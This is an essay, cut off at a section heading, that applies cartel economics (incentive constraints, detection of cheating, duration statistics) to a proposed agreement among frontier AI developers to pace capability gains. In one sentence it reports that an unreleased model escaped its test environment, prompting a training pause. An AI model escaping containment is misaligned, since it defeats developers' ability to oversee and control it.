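# Market conditions that predict how long cartels last, and how frontier AI development scores on them

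## What makes a cartel hold, and why compare an AI slowdown to one?

A cartel is a group of competing firms that explicitly agree to restrain competition, usually over price, output or customers. The members sell less, charge more and divide the extra profit. The United States and the European Union now prohibit nearly all such agreements, but many countries once allowed them. Economists can therefore study both the court files of secret cartels and the public records of legal ones. Some lasted decades and others fell apart within months, and much of the research tries to explain the difference.

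Frontier AI developers, the companies whose best models are among the most capable in existence, have begun to discuss a similarly structured agreement. Under a pacing agreement, they would limit how fast or how far they increase their models' capabilities. The purpose would be safety rather than higher prices, but each company would still give up something it could otherwise gain, on the understanding that its rivals do the same. Cartels provide hundreds of recorded cases of rivals keeping or breaking that kind of promise.

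### Three problems

*What Determines Cartel Success?* (Levenstein and Suslow, 2006), a survey of the empirical research, counts as cartels only explicit agreements among private producers to fix prices or divide markets. It leaves out tacit collusion, in which firms keep prices high by watching one another without agreeing to. It also leaves out state-run cartels such as OPEC, the oil exporters' organisation, because governments pursue political aims as well as profit and have means of enforcement that firms lack. This second exclusion matters for AI because a government-backed agreement to slow development would fall somewhere between the private cartels in the data and the state-run ones outside it.

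A new cartel faces three problems at once, the first of which is agreeing on terms. Many different prices would leave every member better off than open competition would, and each price allows many ways to divide the reduced output. The members must settle on one arrangement and accept its division of the profit as fair. Firms with different costs will want different prices, and there may be no obvious price to agree on.

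The members also have to prevent cheating. When the price is above the cost of making one more unit, any member can earn more by cutting its own price slightly and selling more, but if they all do this, the cartel collapses.

Cartels also face competition from outsiders, because high prices attract new producers and encourage existing non-members to expand. Levenstein and Suslow complain that most theoretical models ignore entry or assume it away, although it is one of the biggest challenges real cartels face. A cartel has to keep solving these problems because costs and demand shift, and terms that suited everyone at the start may stop suiting some members.

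### The arithmetic of keeping an agreement

The theory of cheating rests on one comparison: what a firm expects to earn by keeping the agreement against what it expects to earn by defecting, that is, by breaking the agreement for its own gain while the others keep it. The requirement that keeping pays at least as well is the incentive constraint. Ivaldi, Jullien and colleagues (2003), in *The Economics of Tacit Collusion*, a report for the European Commission's competition department, derive it for the plainest market imaginable. (Their subject is tacit collusion, but the arithmetic is the same for an explicit cartel that cannot ask a court to enforce its terms.)

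Suppose that *n* firms sell an identical product, have the same unit cost, and compete in the same market indefinitely. If they collude, they can earn the monopoly profit Π in each period and split it equally. If one firm undercuts the others, they all compete on price from then on, which drives every firm's profit to zero.

The discount factor, *d*, is the value today of one unit of profit next period. It lies between 0 and 1 and is close to 1 for a patient firm. If the only reason to prefer money now is that it earns interest at a rate *R*, then *d* = 1/(1 + *R*), so an interest rate of 10 per cent gives a *d* of about 0.91.

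A firm that keeps the agreement earns its share now, the same share next period at a discount of *d*, the same again at a discount of *d*², and so on:

(Π/*n*) × (1 + *d* + *d*² + *d*³ + …) = (Π/*n*) / (1 − *d*)

If *S* is the infinite sum in brackets, multiplying every term by *d* gives *S* without its leading 1. So *dS* = *S* − 1, and therefore *S* = 1/(1 − *d*).

A firm that defects cuts its price by a hair, takes every customer and earns the whole of Π, once. After that it earns nothing. Keeping the agreement is at least as good as defecting if

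(Π/*n*) / (1 − *d*) ≥ Π

Π cancels from both sides, and what remains is

*d* ≥ 1 − 1/*n*

With two firms, the threshold is 0.5. Suppose they can jointly earn 100 million dollars a year. Each firm gets 50 million a year by keeping the agreement, or 100 million once by defecting. If *d* is 0.9, the yearly 50 million is worth 500 million today, so each firm earns more by keeping the agreement. If *d* is 0.4, it is worth only about 83 million, and both firms will defect. The threshold rises as firms are added, because each firm's share of the joint profit shrinks while the payoff from defecting stays the same.

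Π cancels because the reward for restraint and the reward for defection grow in proportion. In this model, a cartel in an enormous market is therefore no harder to hold together than one in a small market, and a large amount of money at stake is not by itself a reason to expect an agreement to fail.

Taken literally, the constraint is also very lenient. A threshold of 0.5 corresponds to an interest rate of 100 per cent per period, and few firms are that impatient. Most of the difficulty lies in the assumptions. A "period" is the time rivals need to notice a breach and respond, which may be long. Any chance that a firm loses its future profits, because a newcomer takes them or the firm goes under, has the same effect as a lower *d*. And it is seldom the case that every firm earns zero profit after a breach.

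That last assumption is simple to relax. Levenstein and Suslow (2010), in *Breaking Up Is Hard to Do*, a statistical study of how long international cartels lasted, state the constraint in a general form with separate terms for a firm's profit while the agreement holds, its profit in the period when it defects, and its profit afterwards. Call these *K* for keeping, *B* for the breach and *A* for the aftermath. If each stays constant over time, the constraint becomes

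*d* ≥ (*B* − *K*) / (*B* − *A*)

If a firm earns half the monopoly profit under the agreement, all of it while defecting, and nothing after the collapse, the formula gives the same two-firm threshold of 0.5. If a defector can still earn a quarter of the monopoly profit after the collapse, the threshold rises to 0.67. If it can earn as much after the collapse as it did under the agreement (*A* equal to *K*), the threshold reaches 1, and no amount of patience can sustain the agreement.

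### Secret cheating, and the reply from repeated games

The arithmetic above assumes that everyone sees a breach. Stigler (1964), in *A Theory of Oligopoly*, instead assumed that members may be able to cheat secretly. A member that can do so will earn more than one that conforms, so a cartel has to police itself, mostly by detecting breaches. Once rivals discover a secret price cut, they match it, and the cheat loses its advantage.

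Stigler treated detection as a problem of probability. If *p* is the chance that some rival hears about one price cut, the chance that rivals hear about at least one of *m* cuts is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*m*. Even if *p* is only 1 in 100, a firm that cuts its price for 100 customers has a 63 per cent chance of exposure, and with 1,000 customers exposure is almost certain. A sensible cheat therefore offers discounts to a few large buyers. Rivals who cannot see the discounts have to infer them from lost customers, who may have left for other reasons. *Introduction to Stigler's Theory of Oligopoly* (Carlton and Peltzman, 2010) compares a cartel member to a gambler who suspects a loaded die. Losing 20 rounds out of 50, when chance would predict 15, might be bad luck, but losing 400 out of 1,000 probably isn't.

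Stigler insisted that "no conspiracy can neglect the problem of enforcement". He argued that a cartel with weak policing must either set its price close to the competitive level, so that members gain little by cheating, or confine itself to the parts of the market where policing works. He also warned that the published record exaggerates failure, since a conspiracy that avoids collapse is less likely to come to light. Many economists nevertheless took from him the stronger lesson that secret cheating dooms cartels.

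Game theorists later replied that firms that expect to meet again can make cheating unprofitable by threatening to retaliate, provided they are patient and well informed. The incentive constraint describes this repeated interaction. Ivaldi and colleagues add two requirements for the threat to work. Retaliation must cost the cheating firm more than it gained, and carrying out the threat must still be in the other firms' interest after the cheating has happened.

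The reply also changes how one reads the history. In some of the models that Levenstein and Suslow review, firms whose sales suddenly fall cannot tell a slump from a cheat, and they start a price war either way. The price war keeps cheating unattractive, and afterwards the members go back to their high prices. What looks from outside like a cartel's collapse may be the way it keeps its members in line. (This is a nuisance for anyone trying to measure how long cartels last.)

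Stigler explains why an agreement might fail, but repeated-game theory shows that it need not. Neither is enough to predict what will happen in a given industry. If firms are patient enough, the theory allows nearly any outcome between full competition and full monopoly, and Ivaldi and colleagues concede that it does little to predict which one a particular industry will reach. Levenstein and Suslow conclude that whether and when cartels succeed is an empirical question.

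### What a pacing agreement would restrain

A price cartel restrains prices or quantities, but a pacing agreement could restrain several quite different things. The temptation to break it depends on which of them it restrains.

An agreement to slow AI development could cover training runs, the long and expensive computations that produce a new model. OpenAI paused its frontier training in August 2026 after an unreleased model escaped its test environment (Heath, 2026, *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*). Under an agreement, several companies would pause together. An agreement could instead cover capability levels. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* (November 2026) argues for limits on how capable AI becomes relative to people, with developers having to show adequate safeguards at each threshold before they go further. An agreement could also cover only releases,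 so a company could train any model but couldn't offer it to customers until it had passed agreed tests. Limiting releases costs revenue but leaves the company free to use the model internally, including to build the next one.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026), the chief executive of the AI developer Anthropic, proposes limits on the rate of AI progress. He defines pacing as companies taking enough time to make their models safe, with outside evaluators confirming it, and says this does not mean halting training. Within hours of the essay's publication on 12 September 2026, leaders of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI endorsed slower development, according to *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026). Later that month, six AI companies signed a voluntary safety accord with the White House that deals with internal controls, audits and board oversight, according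 to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026). This accord is not a pacing agreement, because a company can adopt such measures without slowing development.

A developer that broke a pacing agreement would do so mostly because the others were keeping it. If it went on training while its rivals waited, it could offer the best model on the market and win their customers. According to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), OpenAI argues that a lab that holds back alone can lose ground, and describes its own pause as a competitive disadvantage. Amodei warns of a race to the bottom driven by commercial incentives.

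A further reason has no close counterpart in a market for cement or vitamins. Amodei writes that AI's growing ability to build the next generation of AI is now the main force behind its faster progress. If so, a developer that defects gains more than one period of extra profit, because its lead may help it extend that lead. In the notation above, *A* rises towards *K*, and once it reaches *K*, patience no longer helps sustain the agreement.

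Fear of the technology, by contrast, makes an agreement easier to sustain. A developer that believes an unrestrained race could end in catastrophe will expect the agreement's collapse to leave it far worse off than ordinary competition would. If *A* is −1 (a loss as large as the whole monopoly profit) instead of 0, the two-firm threshold falls from 0.5 to 0.25. How well a pacing agreement holds may therefore depend a good deal on what each developer actually believes about the danger, which its rivals cannot observe.

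An AI slowdown faces the same three problems as a cartel. On terms, Berkowitz doubted whether the four companies even agreed on what "slow" means. On cheating, Amodei's first step is to place outside evaluators inside each company, with the same access as an employee, so that others can verify its commitments. On outsiders, Amodei accepts that companies in democracies can slow down only by as much as their lead over Chinese developers, since a longer delay would let a developer outside the agreement take the lead.

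### The textbook checklist

From the same reasoning, we can list market conditions that should help an agreement last. Competition authorities use similar lists to judge whether a merger would make collusion easier. The numbers in the table come from applying the formulas of Ivaldi and colleagues to two firms, starting from the basic threshold of 0.5. A higher number means the agreement is harder to keep.

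| Condition said to help | Reasoning | Threshold for *d* when the condition weakens |
|---|---|---|
| Few firms | Terms are easier to settle, and each member has a larger share to lose | 0.67 with three firms |
| Similar products | Terms are simpler and breaches easier to spot, but a cheat also wins customers more easily | No single answer |
| Stable demand | In a boom, cheating gains more than usual while later punishment costs only the usual amount | 0.55 if demand swings 20 per cent above and below its average |
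| Little entry | Newcomers take the future profits that make restraint worthwhile | 0.56 if an entrant has a 20 per cent chance of appearing each period |
| Slow innovation | A breakthrough can drive rivals out of the market and end the agreement | 0.63 if a breakthrough has a 20 per cent chance of arriving each period |

These figures are not estimates from data. Each comes from changing one feature of a hypothetical market and holding the rest constant. The gap between the last two rows is still suggestive. In the model, an entrant spoils one period's profit and then leaves, while a breakthrough ends the agreement permanently, so the same 20 per cent matters more for a breakthrough.

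Financial health also matters, but it changes *d* itself rather than the threshold. Levenstein and Suslow, in their study of international cartels, explain that a firm with heavy debts needs cash soon, and that a firm close to leaving the market has little future profit to lose if the others punish it.

The claims about product similarity and demand growth are shaky even in theory. Ivaldi and colleagues find that the effect of product differences on collusion is ambiguous when products merely suit different tastes, because loyal customers make both a cheat's price cut and the punishment for it less effective. They expect collusion to be harder when one firm's product is better, because that firm gains more from cheating and has less to fear afterwards. Competition authorities usually assume that similar products make collusion easier. Growing demand helps collusion if the set of firms is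 fixed, because future profits are larger than today's. At 20 per cent growth per period, the threshold drops to 0.42. Authorities often take the opposite view, and a plausible reason is that growing markets attract entrants.

Everything in the table is a claim to test against the record of real cartels. Frontier AI then gets one of three scores on each condition. "Favourable" means the evidence links the condition to longer-lasting agreements and frontier AI meets it. "Unfavourable" means the evidence supports the link but frontier AI doesn't meet the condition. "Unclear" means the cartel studies disagree, or nobody can say with confidence whether frontier AI meets the condition.

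The scores can't simply be added up, because the conditions depend on one another. For example, the number of firms in a market depends partly on how hard it is to enter. A successful cartel can also undermine itself, because high prices keep weak producers in business and so increase the number of firms that must cooperate.

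## How long do cartels last, and what ends them?

Researchers usually measure a cartel's success by how long it lasted, because dates are easier to find than profits. This is a rough measure, as a British government survey found industries whose members had signed agreements and then carried them out only partly or not at all. Most of the evidence on market conditions comes from comparing durations, so it can be no more reliable than they are.

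### From eleven months to a hundred years

Levenstein and Suslow's 2006 survey collects studies of cartels from two centuries. Three of the studies, by Eckbo (1976), Griffin (1989) and Suslow (2005), cover international cartels and record why they ended. Most of these cartels operated when few governments outside the United States prosecuted cartels. *Are Cartels Forever?* (Polemis, 2024) examines 180 international cartels from an OECD database of cases that competition authorities have decided since 2012.

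| Sample | Number of cartels | Average duration in years |
|---|---|---|
| International, 1819–1964 (Eckbo, two samples) | 23 and 29 | 3.8 and 4.6 |
| International, 1888–1984 (Griffin) | 54 | 7.3 |
| International, 1920–1939 (Suslow) | 71 | 3.7 without those cut short by war, 8.3 with them |
| US prosecutions, 1950–1969 | Part of a set of 989 | 7.5 |
| US prosecutions, 1955–1997 | 688 | 5.4 |
| Legal US export cartels, 1918–1965 | 125 | 5.3 (median) |
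| Legal Japanese export cartels | 40 | 10 |
| Case studies of nineteen industries | 50 episodes | 14 (median 6) |
| International, convicted since 1990 (Levenstein and Suslow) | 81 | 8.1 (median 7) |
| International, 2012–2021 (Polemis) | 180 | 6.3 (median 5) |

Excluding the case studies, average cartel duration in the older samples ranges from 3.7 to 10 years, and both extremes need explaining. Suslow's 3.7-year average covers only the 28 cartels that the Second World War did not cut short. She also counted a cartel as new whenever it rewrote its contract after losing a key member or to admit an important new one. Her full set averaged 8.3 years, so the other 43 cartels had lasted an average of about 11 years. Long-lived cartels were more likely to be still running when the war came, so leaving out the cartels it interrupted lowers the average substantially.

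Japanese export cartels that had their government's active support lasted ten years on average, and only one in eight ended within five years. Among American export cartels, which were exempt from antitrust law, about 52 per cent survived to year five and 46 per cent to year six. The American cartels that sold through a joint agency had a median life of 4.5 years, compared with 7.4 for those whose members shipped separately. Levenstein and Suslow suspect that the longer-lived group often wasn't fixing prices, and so had little to disagree about.

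Cartel lifespans also vary widely around the averages. A cartel in aluminium phosphide, a pesticide, lasted from January to November 1990 and collapsed because one major producer would not agree to higher prices. The De Beers diamond cartel lasted a hundred years before its first breakdown. Griffin's sample contains a one-year cartel and a 29-year cartel in the same market, wheat, so the industry alone doesn't determine how long a cartel lasts. In a sample of 42 international cartels from the 1990s, many lasted a single year, about twice as many lasted four to six, and a few lasted two decades. Polemis finds a similar distribution, with a cluster at one and two years and a maximum of 28.

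Cartels, which last five or six years on average, are not unusually fragile compared with new businesses, the benchmark Levenstein and Suslow suggest. Of the firms that entered American industries between 1963 and 1982, 61.5 per cent had left within five years and almost 80 per cent within ten. For a pacing agreement, though, the cluster of early failures matters more than the average, because developers that wanted two or three extra years for safety work would gain little from the chance that their agreement might last for twenty.

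### Eighty-one cartels, one year at a time

The most useful source on why some cartels outlast others is Levenstein and Suslow's study of 81 international cartels that the United States or the European Union had convicted since 1990. The EU alone convicted 41, the US alone 19, and both convicted 21. The earliest cartel, in organic peroxides, began in 1971, and the last to end, in marine hose, broke up in 2007. Forty per cent were in chemicals. Most of the rest sold other intermediate goods or specialised services, and none sold final consumer goods.

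Levenstein and Suslow counted each cartel as starting with the first known agreement between any two members and ending when members gave up trying to collude. Thirty per cent lasted less than five years and 23 per cent more than ten. These shares imply that the yearly risk of ending was roughly twice as high between years five and ten as in the first four years. That difference is partly due to sampling, since prosecutors seldom catch cartels that collapse within months. But the 2006 survey also reports a finding that cartels in their tenth year were 28 to 48 per cent more likely to dissolve than those in their fifth.

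Each observation is one cartel-year, meaning one year in the life of one cartel, and the sample has 654. A cartel that lasted eight years supplies eight observations, seven in which it survived and one in which it ended. The researchers could therefore match each year's outcome to that year's conditions, such as how heavily indebted the members were. They could not do this for how a cartel organised itself, because the records rarely show when members adopted a practice. Instead, if a cartel used a practice at any time, they treated it as if the cartel had used it throughout.

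Levenstein and Suslow then estimate the hazard rate, the probability that a cartel ends in a given year if it has lasted until then. They distinguish natural death from death by antitrust. A cartel dies a natural death when it ends through defection, disagreement or entry, or because a member decides to report it. In a death by antitrust, competition authorities end the cartel without any member having chosen to report it. Statisticians call these competing risks because a cartel that ends one way can no longer end the other way.

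To illustrate the method, suppose 200 cartels are active at the start of a year and half of them have some trait.

| | Without the trait | With the trait | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cartels at the start of the year | 100 | 100 | |
| Natural deaths | 4 | 8 | 2 |
| Deaths by antitrust | 8 | 8 | 1 |
| All deaths | 12 | 16 | 1.33 |

The trait doubles the risk that a cartel collapses on its own but doesn't change the risk that antitrust authorities end it. A researcher who ignored the causes would count 16 cartels in 100 ending instead of 12, an increase of only a third. If these rates held every year, 53 per cent of cartels without the trait would survive five years, against 42 per cent of those with it.

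Real hazards change as cartels age. The model is "proportional" because it assumes that a trait multiplies the hazard by the same factor at every age. If the natural hazard without the trait rises to 6 per cent in year ten, the hazard with it must be 12 per cent. In symbols:

hazard in year *t* = *h*₀(*t*) × exp(*b*₁*x*₁ + *b*₂*x*₂ + …)

Here *h*₀(*t*) is the baseline hazard, each *x* is a characteristic of the cartel or its surroundings, and each *b* measures that characteristic's effect. For a trait coded 1 or 0, a *b* of 0.69 means that having the trait doubles the hazard, because exp(0.69) is about 2. The statistician David Cox showed in 1972 how to estimate the *b*s without knowing the shape of the baseline hazard.

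When estimating natural deaths, the model treats cartels that authorities broke up as censored, meaning they count as survivors until the year of the breakup and then leave the sample. This works well if a cartel's chance of being broken up doesn't depend on how close it is to collapse. If authorities mostly catch cartels that are already failing, the estimate will miss many natural deaths.

The sample has 81 cartel endings in 654 cartel-years, an overall hazard of 12.4 per cent a year. Deaths by antitrust account for 7.5 percentage points of this. The other 4.9 points come from only 32 endings, all natural deaths except two of unknown cause. With so few events, the study could miss a real but moderate effect of a market condition, so a finding of "no significant effect" does not show that the condition has no effect.

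One effect is large enough to stand out. In 1995 an American investigation, with help from an insider, broke up a cartel in the feed additive lysine, and authorities began to pursue international cartels in earnest. They also expanded leniency, the reduction or cancellation of penalties for a member that reports its own cartel. After 1995, the hazard of death by antitrust was 4.4 times as high as before. The hazard of natural death was 4.2 times as high, presumably because leniency gave members a new and cheaper way to defect. (That second estimate is less secure. It falls to 2.1, and is no longer statistically significant, in a version that adds industry concentration and covers only 57 cartels.)

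Polemis finds almost no link between leniency and cartel duration, but this is weak evidence against an effect because Polemis measures leniency only by a number that rises steadily from the first case in the data to the last.

### Cheating, quarrels and newcomers

Several of the older studies also recorded why the cartels ended. Levenstein and Suslow collected the figures below, which are percentages of the cartels or episodes in each sample.

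| Sample | Cheating and disagreement | Entry and substitutes | War and other outside shocks | Antitrust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eckbo, 23 cartels | 44 | 26 | 30 | – |
| Eckbo, 29 cartels | 59 | 41 | – | – |
| Griffin, 54 cartels | 33 | 33 | 50, including antitrust | – |
| Suslow, 71 cartels | 24 | 15 | 42 | 18 |
| Case studies, 50 episodes | Cheating under 10, bargaining about 25 | Just over 33 | About 15 | Just over 10 |

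The case studies seem to contradict the other evidence. Entry by outsiders ended just over a third of their fifty episodes and cheating ended only three, whereas cheating and disagreement ended about half of the cartels in Eckbo's samples.

Much of the conflict comes from how the researchers sorted their cases. Eckbo, Griffin and Suslow put cartels in which a member secretly undercut the others in the same category as cartels whose members openly failed to agree on prices or shares. The case studies count them separately. Adding the quarter that ended over bargaining to the few that ended through cheating gives about a third, the same as Griffin's figure.

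The boundaries between other causes are just as unclear. Griffin allowed more than one cause for a cartel's collapse, so his percentages add up to more than 100. His category of outside shocks includes reorganisations of the cartel, some of which were probably disputes over terms. In the case studies, an episode counts as a bargaining failure if a cartel invited a newcomer to join but they could not agree on the newcomer's share. Outsiders therefore probably have more influence than the table shows.

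War is also an awkward category. The Second World War ended twelve of Griffin's cartels, but we learn little about their markets from that. Other endings fairly labeled "war" can be due to a change in the members' incentives. Before the First World War, the American company Dow Chemical had agreed to leave certain regions to German bromine producers. When the war stopped the Germans from exporting, they could no longer punish Dow for breaking the agreement, so it began selling in their regions.

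The studies also differ in how much detail the researchers had. A historian with a cartel's letters and minutes can often tell whether a price war was a fight over the cartel's terms or a punishment for cheating, which is usually impossible for someone classifying dozens of cartels from short descriptions. The case studies are therefore more trustworthy on this point, but historians choose cartels that left good records, and those tend to be the successful ones. Levenstein and Suslow think successful cartels invest so much in monitoring their members that cheating becomes a secondary problem. Cartels that never controlled cheating may have left no records, so the case studies may understate how common it is.

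Even good records don't always settle how long a cartel lasted or what ended it. The Joint Executive Committee, a nineteenth-century cartel of American railways, is one of the most closely studied. MacAvoy (1965) argued that the railway cartels of the period failed because they could not prevent cheating. Later economists used the price wars of the same period to work out how cartels keep their members from cheating.

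Levenstein and Suslow conclude that cartels fail most often because of entry and bargaining problems, and less often because of secret cheating. The evidence supports this, but by a smaller margin than the case studies alone would suggest. Bargaining problems tend to come earlier than entry, since bargaining sometimes gets easier as members learn to work together, while outsiders need time to respond to high prices. If a pacing agreement followed the same course, its members would first struggle to agree on what each had to give up, and would later worry more about developers that had never joined.

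### Legal endings with economic causes

Legal action seems to have ended most of the 81 cartels in the sample. Authorities broke up 29 after acting on whistleblowers, complaints from competitors and other leads. Another 13 ended through follow-on investigations, which start when a firm already in trouble over one cartel gives evidence about another. A member's application for leniency led to the end of 17, and customers' complaints led to the end of seven. Only six cartels ended mainly because members cheated, and seven mainly because the fringe (producers outside the cartel) grew. The cause is unknown for the remaining two.

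Levenstein and Suslow argue that market conditions affect how long modern cartels last, and that prosecution alone does not explain why they end. Their best evidence is the conduct of one company in two cartels.

The French chemicals company Rhône-Poulenc faced charges over a vitamin cartel. To reduce its penalty, it told the European Commission about a second cartel, in methionine, an amino acid for animal feed. It did not mention a third cartel, in methylglucamine, a chemical used in medical imaging, and the Commission later fined it for taking part.

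Rhône-Poulenc reported the methionine cartel, which was no longer profitable, but kept quiet about the methylglucamine cartel, which still was. Monsanto, a large and growing American methionine producer, had refused to join the methionine cartel, and the cartel no longer had much effect on prices. The two members of the methylglucamine cartel controlled the whole world market.

In a table of causes, a case like methionine is classified as a follow-on investigation and so counted as ended by antitrust enforcement, although an outsider had already done most of the damage to the cartel. Leniency applications can also hide economic causes. Shell reported a candle wax cartel in March 2005, a month after its members failed to agree on prices at a meeting in Hamburg. A member of a laminated tube cartel reported it because the company wanted to enter the American market and the agreement kept it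 out.

Levenstein and Suslow correct for part of this problem by counting leniency applications as natural deaths. They still count the follow-on cases as ended by antitrust action, so their estimates probably understate how often economic pressure ends cartels. This matters for a pacing agreement with government permission, because a developer that no longer gained from the agreement would still have reason to leave, even without the threat of prosecution.

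### The cartels nobody caught

Even for convicted cartels, the dates can be uncertain. Members of the organic peroxides cartel agreed that tensions had risen around 1992, but two called this the end of one cartel and the start of another, and a third called it a bad period in a single cartel. The US Department of Justice dated the graphite electrodes cartel from July 1992 to June 1997, while the European Commission dated it from May 1992 to 1996 or 1998, depending on the company. Most modern cases end in plea bargains in which governments settle on one unbroken period, so any temporary collapse goes unrecorded.

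Older records do show such collapses. Eckbo lists six aluminium cartels that began between 1901 and 1931 and lasted 5, 2, 2, 3, 4 and 5 years. One could count these as six failures with an average life of 3.5 years, or as one relationship that lasted about 35 years with interruptions. The distinction makes little practical difference for a price cartel, since the members can raise prices again once they agree to cooperate. An interruption could do more lasting damage to a pacing agreement, because developers would keep any capabilities they gained while it was suspended.

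A larger problem is that most modern samples include only detected cartels. Levenstein and Suslow expect this to exaggerate durations, because cartels that collapse quickly may never attract attention. Tougher enforcement may temporarily add to this bias, because if the weakest cartels collapse as soon as the risk of detection rises, only the sturdier ones are left to catch. In Levenstein and Suslow's sample, the cartels that ended through leniency applications had lasted 10.3 years on average, longer than any other group. Other economists have assumed the opposite bias, reasoning that a detected cartel would have lasted longer if nobody had caught it.

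Harrington and Wei, in *What Can the Duration of Discovered Cartels Tell Us* (2017), worked out when each side is right. In their model, every active cartel has a probability *c* of collapsing in a given year and a probability *q* of discovery if it doesn't collapse. If all cartels have the same *c* and *q*, the average duration is

1 / (*c* + *q* − *cq*)

With both probabilities at 10 per cent, the average cartel lasts 5.3 years. The average is the same for discovered cartels as for all cartels. Discovery shortens a cartel's life, but in this simple case it removes the same fraction of cartels at every age, so the ones that authorities find are a representative sample.

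Discovered cartels give a biased estimate of how long cartels last when some cartels are more likely than others to collapse or be detected. Many of those prone to collapse do so before anyone finds them, which makes the discovered ones look too durable. Easily detected cartels are over-represented, and because detection ends them early, they bias the estimate the other way. Harrington and Wei calculated the net error for 81 combinations of assumptions, and in most it was below 20 per cent. In the worst case, where collapse was common and its likelihood varied widely while discovery was rare and nearly uniform, discovered cartels lasted 9.7 years on average, against 7.3 for all cartels.

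A cartel has an estimated 17 per cent chance, on average, of collapsing, being discovered, or both each year, based on a model combined with data on discovered cartels. If that chance stayed constant, 57 per cent of cartels would survive three years and 39 per cent five.

That figure does not carry over directly to a legal pacing agreement, for which only the risk of collapse would matter. Harrington and Wei show that researchers cannot separate this risk from the risk of discovery using only the durations of discovered cartels. Such data are therefore compatible with almost all cartels escaping discovery and with almost none escaping. An earlier estimate of about 15 per cent, which researchers often cite as the yearly chance that authorities catch a cartel, is actually the yearly chance that a cartel ends for any reason.

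One way to avoid this problem is to study legal cartels. *Cartels Uncovered* (Hyytinen, Steen and Toivanen, 2018) examines Finnish manufacturing between 1951 and 1990, when cartels were lawful. Records often don't show whether an industry had a cartel in a given year, so the paper uses a hidden Markov model, which infers from incomplete records whether a cartel existed and how likely one was to form or end. It finds that cartels tended to persist once they had formed, and that almost every manufacturing industry had one by the end of the period.

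Finland's record suggests that the risk of collapse can be low when cartels are legal. This is hard to reconcile with Suslow's average duration of 3.7 years, since many of the cartels she studied were also legal. Part of the difference must come from her stricter way of counting, since researchers who record only whether an industry has a cartel can count an old agreement and its replacement as one. The Finnish cartels also operated within one country and legal system, whereas Suslow's spanned several, as an agreement among the world's frontier AI developers would have to.

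## Do agreements among few firms last longer, and how few are the frontier developers?

A small number of firms is near the top of most lists of conditions that help cartels. The OECD's *Serial Offenders* (2015), a paper on industries that collude repeatedly, includes both concentration and similarity among competitors, but notes that economists have not agreed on how much weight each factor deserves. The theoretical case that agreements among few firms last longer is strong, but the record of real cartels supports it much less than one would expect.

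### What each extra member costs

Under the constraint *d* ≥ 1 − 1/*n*, the threshold rises from 0.5 with two members to 0.8 with five and 0.9 with ten.

These thresholds are easier to picture as delays. Suppose that firms discount the future at 10 per cent a year, and that a cheat keeps the whole market until its rivals notice and respond. If that takes *L* years, a dollar earned after the response is worth 1/1.1^*L* dollars today, and the agreement holds as long as

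1/1.1^*L* ≥ 1 − 1/*n*

Two firms can tolerate a delay of seven years. Ten firms can tolerate little more than one.

| Members | Threshold for *d* | Longest tolerable delay | Pairs of members | Chance that all join, if each refuses with probability 10 per cent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 7.3 years | 1 | 81 per cent |
| 5 | 0.8 | 2.3 years | 10 | 59 per cent |
| 10 | 0.9 | 1.1 years | 45 | 35 per cent |

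The last two columns concern bargaining, which the constraint leaves out. A larger group has more pairs of firms that can fall out and more firms that can refuse to agree. Firms in a larger group also find it harder to monitor one another. A firm will almost certainly notice if its only rival cheats and takes 9 per cent of the market from it, but if the cheat takes that 9 per cent from nine rivals, each loses one percentage point and may blame an ordinary bad month.

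In Selten's (1973) model of cartel formation, the dividing line between few and many is five firms. As Levenstein and Suslow explain the model, staying outside the cartel becomes more attractive as the number of competitors grows.

### The record of real cartels

The 81 convicted cartels that Levenstein and Suslow studied had 7.4 members on average. The smallest, including two vitamin cartels dominated by Hoffmann-La Roche and BASF, had two members, and the largest, in shipping, had 35. Each additional member was associated with a 6% lower hazard of collapse ("natural death"), but this estimate is well within the range of chance.

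The published figures imply that each extra member multiplies the yearly risk of collapse by between roughly 0.83 and 1.06 (95 per cent confidence interval). Five extra members would cut the risk by 60 per cent at the low end of that range and raise it by about a third at the high end. The data are therefore compatible with a moderate version of the textbook claim as well as its opposite. Levenstein and Suslow also looked for a jump in risk at Selten's threshold of five firms and found none.

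Concentration, measured by the share of the market that the four largest firms hold, did no better. Its estimated effect on natural death was almost exactly zero. But this figure was available for only 57 cartels, and half of the sample came from industries where it was 80 per cent or more. The comparison is therefore mostly between concentrated markets and very concentrated ones, which is a poor test of whether concentration matters.

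Levenstein and Suslow write that every comparable study in every era has found no effect of member numbers on how long cartels last. But their own earlier survey reports that Posner (1970) found larger American cartels lasted longer. Of those with more than ten members, 64 per cent lasted at least six years, against 52 per cent of the smaller ones. The comparison included only 28 large cartels, though, and chance alone could produce a gap of about that size. Posner also measured the time from the start of a conspiracy to the filing of a complaint, so the figures partly reflect how long cartels escaped notice.

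Dick (1996), who studied legal American export cartels, found a statistically significant effect in the same direction. One of the international studies in the survey found the opposite effect, but it was not statistically significant. Hay and Kelley (1974) had too few cartels with many members to draw conclusions about the number of firms, but most of their conspiracies that lasted ten years or more were in highly concentrated markets. This may be weaker evidence than it seems, because most of their cartels had few members. Concentration had no significant effect on how long Japanese export cartels lasted.

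The older studies agree more about the share of the market that a cartel controls. Dick, Marquez (1994) and Suslow (2005) all found that cartels lasted longer when this share was larger. A cartel's market share is different from market concentration, though it is often treated as evidence about it. A hundred small firms control the whole market if they all join the cartel, while two large firms control less than that if a third large firm stays out. The three studies therefore support the importance of having few outsiders.

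Marquez also found that cartels lasted longer when their output was more concentrated among their members, measured by the sum of the members' squared shares. That sum rises when there are fewer members or when their shares are less equal. It is 0.20 for five equal firms, but 0.40 if one of the five has 60 per cent and the others have 10 per cent each. The result could therefore mean that small groups last longer, or that groups with a dominant member do.

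Levenstein and Suslow's case studies provide some of the best evidence against a simple rule that cartels with fewer members last longer. The Joint Executive Committee, the cartel of northern American railways, had three or four members, and its episodes lasted 1.7 years on average. A cartel of southern railways in the same period had fifteen members, and its episodes averaged five years. The southern cartel may have lasted longer because its lines connected with each other less and so competed less directly, or because they were too weak to survive a long rate war. Either factor would have to outweigh the effect of having about four times as many members. In the same set of cases, a coal cartel with 70 to 100 members lasted twenty years, and a rayon cartel with two members lasted eight.

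### Why the numbers don't show up

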